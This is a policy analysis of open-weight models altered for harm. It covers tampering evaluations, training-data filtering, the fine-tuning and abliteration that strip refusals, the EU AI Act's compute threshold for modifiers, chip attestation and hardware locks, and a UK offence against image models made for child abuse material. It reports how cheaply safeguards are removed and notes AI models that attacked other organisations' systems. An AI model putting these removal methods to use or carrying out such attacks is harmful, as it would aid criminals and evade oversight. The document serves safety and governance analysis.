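The researchers list several reasons their estimate of the worst case may be too low. Their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try to teach it the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. However, they also tried several other ways of improving the hacking version, and none added more than four percentage points, which supports the estimate.

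A test run before release cannot cover tools that do not exist yet. Attackers can use the published weights for years, with better agent software and training data than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI could repeat the test with the new tools, but if the result were bad, it could no longer withhold the weights.

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of them and counts eight of those as implemented (METR, 2025), while OpenAI counts nine. The changes included a corrected version of the test on published procedures and more training on the skill it measures.

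METR's review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and publishes the new weights.

METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or explain its choice. By METR's account, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published procedures. Much therefore depended on that test. One recommendation was to drop it from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a major gap. An outsider can check that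 the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not whether OpenAI set the thresholds for High correctly.

Some harmful uses don't require altering the model. The New York University researchers who built PromptLock used unmodified copies of gpt-oss, which carried out most of the steps of a ransomware attack. The researchers' own program divided the attack into small tasks, so gpt-oss did not have to plan it, and the result does not contradict OpenAI's. But it shows that a model well below High can still help a criminal. OpenAI designed the test to find catastrophic risks, so a good result does not rule out fraud, harassment or ordinary malware.

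### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If developers could make models harder to alter for harm, there would be fewer harmful copies to detect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by removing certain biology texts from the training data, so that the model never learned what an attacker would want to recover. The researchers, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens.

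Their filter first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training contained fewer than two and were kept. The strictest version of the filter discarded the other 8.42%, including many harmless biology texts. In the final stage of training, this version discarded 9.36% of documents. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, so it discarded only 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

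O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. The questions themselves are harmless. Guessing would get 25% of the four-option questions right, but always choosing the longest answer got 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, which scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

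The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps. In earlier work, safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Ten thousand steps is a small amount of fine-tuning. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $70 to $140 at $2 to $4 per chip-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cheaply train for longer. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. Their texts came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and an attacker might find dangerous material harder to collect.

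A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the summary. A further safeguard, added by later training, blocked many of these answers, but no model they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. This matters for tests like OpenAI's, in which the altered model could search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. That is reasonable for isolated facts, but less convincing if the model can combine them or explain them to a novice.

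Filtering also seems to work only for specialised knowledge. Other studies have found that it does not reliably stop a model from producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. It would probably do little against scam messages, because writing them takes only ordinary language skills.

Filtering only part of the hazardous material from training data may have no measurable effect on what a model learns. OpenAI filtered such material from gpt-oss's training data, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model whose training data OpenAI had not reduced this way, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. This is weak evidence about filtering because the models may differ in other ways, but a model can evidently learn much of the same biology from half as much text.

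Safeguards added after training are more fragile. In their 2026 risk management framework, Tse and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training undid both a model's refusals and its "unlearning" of dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and even training on unrelated material can bring it back. Developers can also overestimate how long a safeguard lasts if they test it against only a few kinds of change.

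### Z.ai's two-week delay

Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. They found no tampering evaluations in the technical reports for most such models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of policies in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model's weights. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

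Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, announcing on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. In the meantime, selected security companies could use the model in controlled environments.

Those two weeks were the last period in which someone could observe all use of the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards. The delay gave defenders time to look for flaws before attackers had the weights. But vetted partners are unlikely to behave like criminals, so watching them would reveal little about later misuse. The strengthened safeguards also did not prevent others from publishing altered copies within days.

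Z.ai had also already done some of the work an attacker would otherwise have to do. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. OpenAI gave its hacking version of gpt-oss similar training to simulate an attacker, and kept that version private. Z.ai did it to make a better product, so anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 got a model that already had this training.

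### The case for release

Z.ai argues that the same skills help defenders. It claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it has offered to scan open-source projects. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Tse and colleagues cite the announcement to argue that with open weights, defenders can respond faster by adapting a model and running it on their own computers, and do not have to depend on a few closed providers.

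Hugging Face's experience supports the second argument. The company said it used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping. An investigator has to study malicious code and may need a model that will discuss it. NVIDIA and Z.ai both gain commercially from the spread of open-weight models, but Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows a real benefit that a tampering evaluation would not measure. A developer needs to run that evaluation and weigh its results against such benefits.

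### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues set out how a developer should make this decision. They call for developers to fine-tune every frontier model for harm and test the result before releasing its weights. They also recommend setting a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in hosted ones, because the developer will have fewer ways to limit the damage.

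The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish the weights of a green model only if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards. A developer should release a yellow model gradually or with restrictions, for example to approved researchers first. A developer should not release a red model before reassessing the risk. If a model turns out to be red after release, the developer has to rely on hosting sites and others to limit the harm.

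The framework leaves the boundaries between the zones largely to the developer's judgement. Developers are expected to weigh the model's capabilities against who could use it, where, and how well society could cope with the harm, but there is no formula for combining these. Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release. They mention safety evaluations, but not whether Z.ai tested a copy it had altered to be harmful. Anthropic published such a test in September, after the weights were released.

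The framework proposes three indirect ways to monitor misuse after release. Developers can study abuse of similar hosted models, for which providers have logs, and assume that people misuse downloaded models in similar ways. They can also examine altered copies on public sites, and share warnings and incident reports with other organisations.

Each method misses some of the people who matter most. People who choose a local model to avoid being logged may behave differently from those who use a hosted one. Public sites do not include copies that people keep private, and an incident report is possible only if someone connects the harm to a model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that these methods "do not close the visibility gap", but expect them to reveal some kinds of misuse, which could help a developer decide whether to release its next model.

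## The EU rule for modified models, and whether the computing used can be seen

Unlike the voluntary framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the European Union's AI Act is law. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. But someone who modifies a model heavily enough can become the legal provider of the new version.

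The Act does not specify how large the modification has to be. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supply a test. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and bases its decisions on the guidelines.

### One third of the original training

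Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU, and places extra duties on its provider.

A person who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computing as its indicator of a significant difference. The modification has to take more than a third of the operations that went into training the original:

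C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original).

For many language models, the number of operations can be estimated under the guidelines as 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens used in training. Fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so someone who trains all the weights exceeds the threshold if they use more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, so the threshold for that model is about 670 billion tokens.

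Many developers do not publish how much computing they used to train their models. If a modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure for the original model, the guidelines use a third of the general thresholds instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other model.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating modifiers as providers. Its *General FAQ* says they become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses do not develop general-purpose AI models themselves. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write medical notes, for example, should not have to produce technical documentation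 for a system it did not design. Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the model poses systemic risk.

In the guidelines, the European Commission also argues that a modifier who exceeds the threshold should take over the assessment of systemic risk because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of so large a change. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the removal of refusals. If so, an open-weight developer that skips a tampering evaluation has left out part of the risk assessment the law requires.

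### How far below the line a harmful change falls

Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU-hours, according to press accounts. The guidelines convert chip time into operations with the formula

C = N · L · H · U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the top speed of each chip and U the share of that speed it achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, Nvidia's H100 has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% use, it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴, and the job comes to

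2,200 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹ operations.

This is about a thousandth of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic used chips like the H100 at 40% utilization. The Commission's examples assume 50%, which would raise the total by a quarter. Even chips ten times as fast would bring the job to only 1% of the threshold. Some of the hours may have been spent on testing, which the guidelines do not count. If GLM-5.3 does not qualify as a systemic-risk model, the lower fallback threshold applies, and the job reaches about a tenth of it.

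The same speed gives rough figures for other modifications. The figure in the first row is based on one H100 in place of the Financial Times' ordinary hardware, which probably makes the total too high.

| Modification | Chip-hours | Operations | Share of the higher fallback | Share of the lower fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Llama 3.3's safeguards in ten minutes | 0.17 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 / 14 million | 1 / 140,000 |
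| Retraining a filtered model on biology for 10,000 steps | 34 | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1 / 68,000 | 1 / 680 |
| Abliterating GLM-5.3 | 2,200 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 1 / 1,050 | 1 / 10 |
| The million-dollar attacker in OpenAI's tests | 500,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 22% | 22 times over |

The fallbacks would not apply to the last row, because OpenAI has reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. A third of that is 700,000, so an attacker who spent a million dollars making the model more dangerous would still not become its provider.

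The Commission could not fix this by lowering the threshold, because harmless and harmful training can use the same amount of computing. A threshold low enough to include a ten-minute edit would include nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could instead set the threshold aside and argue that a change using little computing had made a significant difference to systemic risk. But its FAQ describes the one-third rule as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, so the modifier would have good grounds to object.

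Someone who keeps an altered model private is probably outside the rule, however much computing the work took, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market. That means supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free. A hobbyist who posts an abliterated model may not be acting commercially, and so may also be outside the rule. Hugging Face does not become the provider instead, because the guidelines assign that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model.

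### What the original developer still has to do

For almost every harmful derivative, then, only the original developer has a provider's duties. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities. To qualify, they must publish the weights, charge nothing for the model and let anyone use, change and redistribute it, although the licence may include proportionate safety restrictions. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

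The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer cannot avoid this classification by citing its safeguards, because the European Commission holds that a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risk after mitigation. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties, and publishing the weights affects each one differently.

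| Duty | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks | The developer can do this on its own copy |
| Assess and reduce risks, including those that come from use | The developer depends on outside reports, and a corrected version reaches only people who install it |
| Track and report serious incidents | The developer learns of an incident only if someone connects the harm to the model |
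| Protect the model against theft | Protection serves no purpose for weights that anyone can download |

The second and third duties depend on the developer being able to learn how people use the model. Tse and colleagues found that many procedures in an earlier framework for advanced AI also depend on the developer's ability to restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a release. The EU's labelling rules have a similar weakness. They have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content since August 2026, but someone who runs a local copy can leave the marks out.

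Incident reporting works better when someone steals a closed model. The AI Office counts a serious security breach, including the copying of a model's weights out of the company, as an incident that the provider must report. The developer's own logs may contain evidence of the theft.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission then focuses on whether they keep to it. Developers that do not sign must show compliance another way and may receive more requests for information. The code's safety chapter calls for monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, which an open-weight developer can do, and analysing the model's inputs and outputs, which it cannot do for copies on other people's machines.

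### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can ask for technical documents, test models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The corrective steps can include recalling a model from the market. Recalling an open-weight model could stop official downloads but would not delete existing copies.

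Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests are a preliminary step, and a formal investigation may or may not follow, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

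Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one about copyright and training data and the other about safety, security, outside testing and how developers monitor their models once they are on the market.

The question about monitoring is easier to answer for a hosted model. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other organisations' systems, one EU official stressed the need for "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers" (Foo, 2026). Those developers were running the models themselves. A company that has published a model's weights could truthfully reply that it cannot see most use of the model. The AI Office could then ask what the company does instead, or use its testing powers to find out what an altered copy can do.

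Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These channels may be more useful for open-weight models, because a company that finds a backdoor in a derivative can report it even if the original developer doesn't know about it.

Staffing limits how much the Office can follow up. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

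### What a cloud company could report

A government could try to observe the computing instead of waiting for someone to declare a modification. Cloud companies are the easiest place to start because they already record what their customers rent. The government could also require them to verify customers' identities and report certain jobs.

The United States began to set up such a system. An executive order of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models, with a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The department published a draft rule in January 2024, and President Trump revoked the order a year later.

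The GLM-5.3 job used about 1/30,000 of that threshold. A much lower threshold would give the authorities more reports than they could handle. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a single chip performs 10²¹ operations in 29 days, so a threshold of 10²¹ would cover anyone who kept one rented chip busy for a month.

A cloud company also cannot tell from a record of hours what the customer did with them. Tom's Hardware estimates that, on eight chips, altering GLM-5.3 would take as long as producing 100 million tokens with it, so the bills for the two jobs would be identical. Identity checks are more useful after a crime, when the police already have an account to ask about.

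Casper and colleagues list customer checks among the tools a developer can use with a hosted model. Cloud companies could restore some of that protection for open-weight models, but not when people use their own computers.

### Chips that attest to what they run

A chip can also provide evidence about itself through a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The chip computes a hash of its built-in software and signs the hash with the key, and an outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer. A valid signature shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has changed its software. If the signed report also covers the programs loaded onto the machine, the outsider can learn which ones ran.

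Chipmakers developed this mainly for customers who want proof that a cloud company cannot read their data. It is part of a protected mode called a trusted execution environment. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compares ten AI chips, of which only Nvidia's H100 and H200 have such a mode.

The owner of a private machine decides whether to switch the mode on and whether to send anyone the report. A person altering a model for harm has no reason to do either. Even a compulsory report would give little evidence of purpose, because the same fine-tuning program can produce a medical model or a dangerous one. A hash of the training data would identify the data only if an inspector already had a copy.

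In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for verifying large training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the records with the developer's account of the training. If the inspectors examine a random share s of all chips, the chance that they miss every chip used in a job on n chips is

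(1 − s)ⁿ.

If inspectors check 1% of chips, a job on 1,000 chips would escape inspection about four times in 100,000, while a job on eight chips would escape 92% of the time. Shavit also deliberately left consumer devices out of the system, so a home computer would never be in the sample.

American lawmakers have been more concerned with where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, called for export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location, to expose smuggling. One way to check location is for a server to request a signed reply from the chip and time it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. As introduced, the bill did not require chips to report what they were computing. A chip bought legally and used at home to fine-tune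 a harmful model would pass the location check.

### Models locked to approved hardware

Clifford and colleagues looked for ways to stop a model from working properly on unapproved chips. They call a lock "soft" if the model still runs on those chips, but slowly or badly, and "hard" if the model becomes useless.

One soft lock takes advantage of the fact that some chips run faster when many of a model's weights are zero. The developer trains the model to minimise

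E(p₁) + λ(ε − E(p₂))²,

where E(p) is the model's error when a share p of its weights is set to zero. The first term keeps the error low at p₁, the share that suits the approved chip. The second pushes the error towards a high value, ε, at the share p₂ that would suit other chips, and λ sets how much this matters. A similar lock makes the model fail when someone compresses it to an unapproved number format. A lock against four-bit compression would inconvenience many ordinary users, since 72% of the formats in the Ollama survey were compressed that far.

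Clifford and colleagues estimate that undoing a soft lock costs about as much as fine-tuning the model, which is a modest extra expense for someone who already plans to fine-tune it.

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the chip, and the chip unscrambles them as it runs the model. One way to get a key is to count how many clock cycles the chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. Nvidia's A100 and GH200 gave different counts, but the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 gave the same one because they share a design. The count has at most 20 bits, so there are only about a million possible keys. A stronger version uses tiny manufacturing differences in a chip's memory and can tie a model to one individual chip. Clifford and colleagues consider it infeasible to reverse-engineer that lock without access to the chip.

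They built working versions and published the code, but they say none of the locks provides security on its own and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them. The locks are also not designed to withstand someone with physical access to the approved hardware.

This makes locking more suitable for closed models, where a thief may have the weights but not the right chip. The developer of an open-weight model wants people to run it on whatever hardware they own, but a locked model would run only on hardware that can unlock it. A lock on future models would also not affect the copies of Llama 3.3 and GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

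### The dispute over monitoring inside chips

Privacy is the most direct objection to having chips monitor their own work. An inspector would need to see some of the training data, weights or prompts to judge whether a job is harmful, and many people run models locally to keep these private. Proponents reply that a chip could report only a hash or a location, and that the rules could apply only to data-centre chips. Both limits would protect ordinary users, but they would also remove most of the chance of recognising a small harmful job.

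Chipmakers have also raised security concerns. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer argued that chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected backdoors in chips it sold there. Proponents distinguish chips that sign reports from chips that accept outside commands, and the first kind is less dangerous. But a reporting system still gives attackers new software to search for flaws, and an owner who wants to forge reports can work on the chip in private for as long as it takes.

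The cost depends on which chips the rules would cover. Data-centre chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and some already have the circuits for attestation, so proponents can reasonably say that the extra hardware would be cheap. Inspectors and secure record-keeping would add yearly costs. Extending the system to home computers would cost far more, because most machines that could run a small modified model are already in use, and their owners would have to replace them or agree to install monitoring.

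## The UK offence of possessing image models made for child sexual abuse material

A government can also outlaw the altered model itself, which requires no reports from chips, cloud companies or developers. The UK Parliament did this in April 2026 for AI models made to produce sexual images of children. Such images, including those made with AI, were already illegal in the UK, but a person could lawfully own or sell a model trained to produce them.

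### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

Much of the evidence for the new offence came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. Developers publish the weights of image models, as they do for language models, and people can add an adapter and run the result on their own computers. The Home Office says in its factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that offenders train off-the-shelf models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders at a significant profit.

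The IWF's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, told MPs in March 2025 that analysts had found dozens of these models trained on real victims, according to the IWF's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025). The Home Office factsheet also describes an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, that linked to models reproducing the likeness of 128 named victims.

The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, and placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

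More searching alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443. But these totals do not show how many of the images came from altered models on private computers, because hosted services also produce some of them. The regulator Ofcom has investigated a chatbot that people used to make such material. The models are therefore better evidence for the new offence than the image counts.

### What the offence covers

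Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. It is also a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the offence should cover an adapter stored separately from its base model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to sex offender registration rules.

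Prosecutors must show that someone made or adapted the model to create child sexual abuse material, but not that the person possessing it ever produced an image. The requirement to show what the model was made or adapted for protects developers of general image models and people who use them lawfully. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

The offence is harder to apply to a model that was adapted to make adult pornography but can also produce images of children. Section 72 sets no numerical test, such as a share of the model's outputs, so a court would have to decide what the adaptation was for.

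Someone who received the model without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person who did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it also has a defence, which could protect a user who downloaded a mislabelled model. The defendant has to prove either defence. Separate defences cover Ofcom, the intelligence agencies and people investigating crime.

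A company that stores files for its users commits no offence if it does not know that one of them is such a model and removes it promptly on finding out. A host that ignores a warning from the IWF or the police could therefore lose this protection. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but probably not to a foreign seller working from another country.

The law covers two kinds of image: those that look like photographs, and "prohibited images", which include some drawings and cartoons. Daniel Jackson, a lawyer quoted in Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, says AI images increasingly fall between the two, which makes it unclear which older offence applies. The new offence largely avoids this problem in England, Wales and Northern Ireland because it covers models for either kind of image. The Scottish version in the Act covers only models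 for images that look like photographs, so the distinction still matters there.

### Whether the offence is in force

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence did not take effect then. The UK government must set the start date for England and Wales, and the governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own. In late August, the official text still listed all three versions of the offence as not in force.

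Some other parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and new offences on pornographic images followed on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). PCB Byrne's account of the November changes does not mention image models. The Free Press Journal describes adapting a model for this purpose as already illegal, but an offence does not come into force just because Parliament has approved it. Until section 72 is in force, police who find such a model without any illegal images cannot charge the owner under it.

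### How a model comes to light

People who distribute models are easier to find than those who only use them, because they must tell customers or other offenders what they have. IWF analysts did not need access to anyone's computer to find the page with links to models of 128 victims.

In other cases, investigators learn of the images first. The National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers* describes a gang that took pictures of pupils from a UK school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them, and tried to blackmail the school. Children can also report images of themselves through the Report Remove service. By the time the IWF published its half-year figures for 2026, the service had received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Such a report can start an investigation, but investigators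 cannot necessarily tell from the image which model produced it or where that model is.

Police may also find a model on a device they have seized for another reason. The Act allows border officers to make a traveller unlock a phone or computer if they reasonably suspect it contains child sexual abuse material. The officers can then scan the device in about 15 seconds for files in the Child Abuse Image Database, a collection of material from UK police investigations.

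In trials, officers examined 44 devices with their owners' consent, and 70% produced useful intelligence. About a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The factsheet does not say how officers chose the travellers, so these figures cannot show how common such material is among travellers in general.

The scan detects only known material, so it would miss a newly made model and any new images made with it. It could still lead police to the model if the owner had kept known abuse images, such as those used for training. If a traveller without a reasonable excuse refuses to unlock a device, officers can arrest them and seize the device for a full examination.

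### What an examiner can establish from the file

Once police have the device, an examiner has to show what the model was made for. The Home Office factsheet does not describe a procedure for this, but several kinds of evidence could help.

| Evidence | What it can show | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A name or description that refers to abuse or to a victim | The maker's purpose, and that the owner had cause to suspect it | Anyone can rename a file |
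| A hash that matches a known model | The file is an exact copy | Any change to the file gives a different hash |
| Abuse images used for training | How someone adapted the model | A person who only downloaded the model may not have them |
| Saved prompts and images | How the owner used the model | The owner may have deleted them |
| The results of a test | What the model can produce | An unaltered model might produce the same thing |

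Section 72 concerns the model's purpose as well as its abilities. If the suspect file is an adapter, an examiner can test the base model with and without it. If only the combination produces illegal images, the adapter is probably responsible. If the base model produces them too, the test is weak evidence of why someone made the adapter, and prosecutors would need other evidence, such as the training images or the seller's messages.

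WeightWatch and similar methods for comparing weights would need testing on image models before a court could rely on them.

A police examiner can use the defence for investigating crime, but companies and researchers who want to test a model for other reasons have had much less protection.

### Permission to test

The only direct way to test whether a model can produce illegal images is to try to make it produce one. If the test succeeds, the tester has created an illegal image, even if they meant to improve the model's safeguards. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that the law therefore blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, developers could not properly check whether their safeguards worked.

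The bill originally let ministers authorise tests only to investigate image generators made for child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider power that would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers could investigate whether a model had been made to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary model could be used to produce them. According to the factsheet, the final Act includes a power to authorise testing.

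Ministers must first set out the defence in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can then authorise particular organisations without asking Parliament each time. The regulations can include conditions and fees, as well as fines for testers who break the rules. In the Lords, the government promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). This caution is reasonable because testers would create and handle material that is a serious crime for anyone else to possess.

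The power could help the developer of an open-weight image model test it before release, but may not allow a full tampering evaluation like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. A developer that trained a copy to produce child sexual abuse images would be making the kind of model that section 72 bans. The memorandum covers testing what a model was made for and what it can do, but does not say whether a tester could adapt one. If testers cannot adapt models, the developer could test only the version it plans to release, and would not learn how easily someone could alter it.

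### Reaching offline models without monitoring them

The offence can apply to a model on a computer that has never been online. Unlike the EU's rule for modified models, it has no computing threshold, so it can cover a small adapter as well as a large model. It doesn't require anyone to monitor ordinary users, who keep the privacy of running a model locally.

The disadvantage is that police need some other reason to look at the device. The Home Office cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children, and says the authorities have identified only a minority of them. Most of these people may never have used an image model, but police cannot search the devices of people they do not know about.

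The offence is therefore likely to be most useful against sellers, who have to reveal themselves to find buyers. Police could charge someone for offering a model without waiting for a sale or an image. The offence could also help when an owner has deleted the images but kept the model. Until there are prosecutions, it is impossible to judge how far the offence will deter people.

### Whether the law could cover text models

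Section 72 covers only models for creating images, so the altered Gemma 3 model would not fall under it just for writing stories that describe child sexual abuse. A text model could be covered if someone adapted it specifically to help create illegal images, because the law also covers things that facilitate their creation.

The Act separately extends the existing ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to guidance on creating such images. A prosecutor might argue that a model's weights contain such guidance if the model gives it when asked, but a court would probably be reluctant to accept this because many general-purpose models could then count as illegal manuals.

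Extending the possession offence to altered text models would be difficult because most have lawful uses. By contrast, an image model trained to reproduce a victim's abuse has no legitimate use outside an investigation or an authorised test. A ban on all abliterated language models would cover security teams as well as criminals. A ban limited to models made for crime would miss most abliterated models, because their makers did not train them for a particular offence.

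Proposals so far have taken other approaches. The IWF's *Criminal Justice Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2024) supported a new offence of "simulating sexual communication with a child", which would cover conduct rather than possession of a model. The 2026 Act also contains an offence of making or supplying tools that generate purported intimate images, but that offence also concerns images.

In February 2026, the government announced that it would require chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content (Mondaq, *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, 2026). Section 248 of the Act lets ministers impose such duties on internet services that generate AI content. Ministers must report on their progress by the end of 2026 unless they have already put draft rules before Parliament. The duties would not apply to a model that someone runs privately on their own computer,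 because it is not an internet service.

A law based on the purpose of the person who has the model would fit text models better. The Fraud Act 2006 already makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes programs and electronic data. Prosecutors could argue that this covers an altered language model kept for writing scam messages. They would have to prove the purpose from evidence such as saved prompts, lists of victims or payments, because someone with a lawful use for the model could have the same file.
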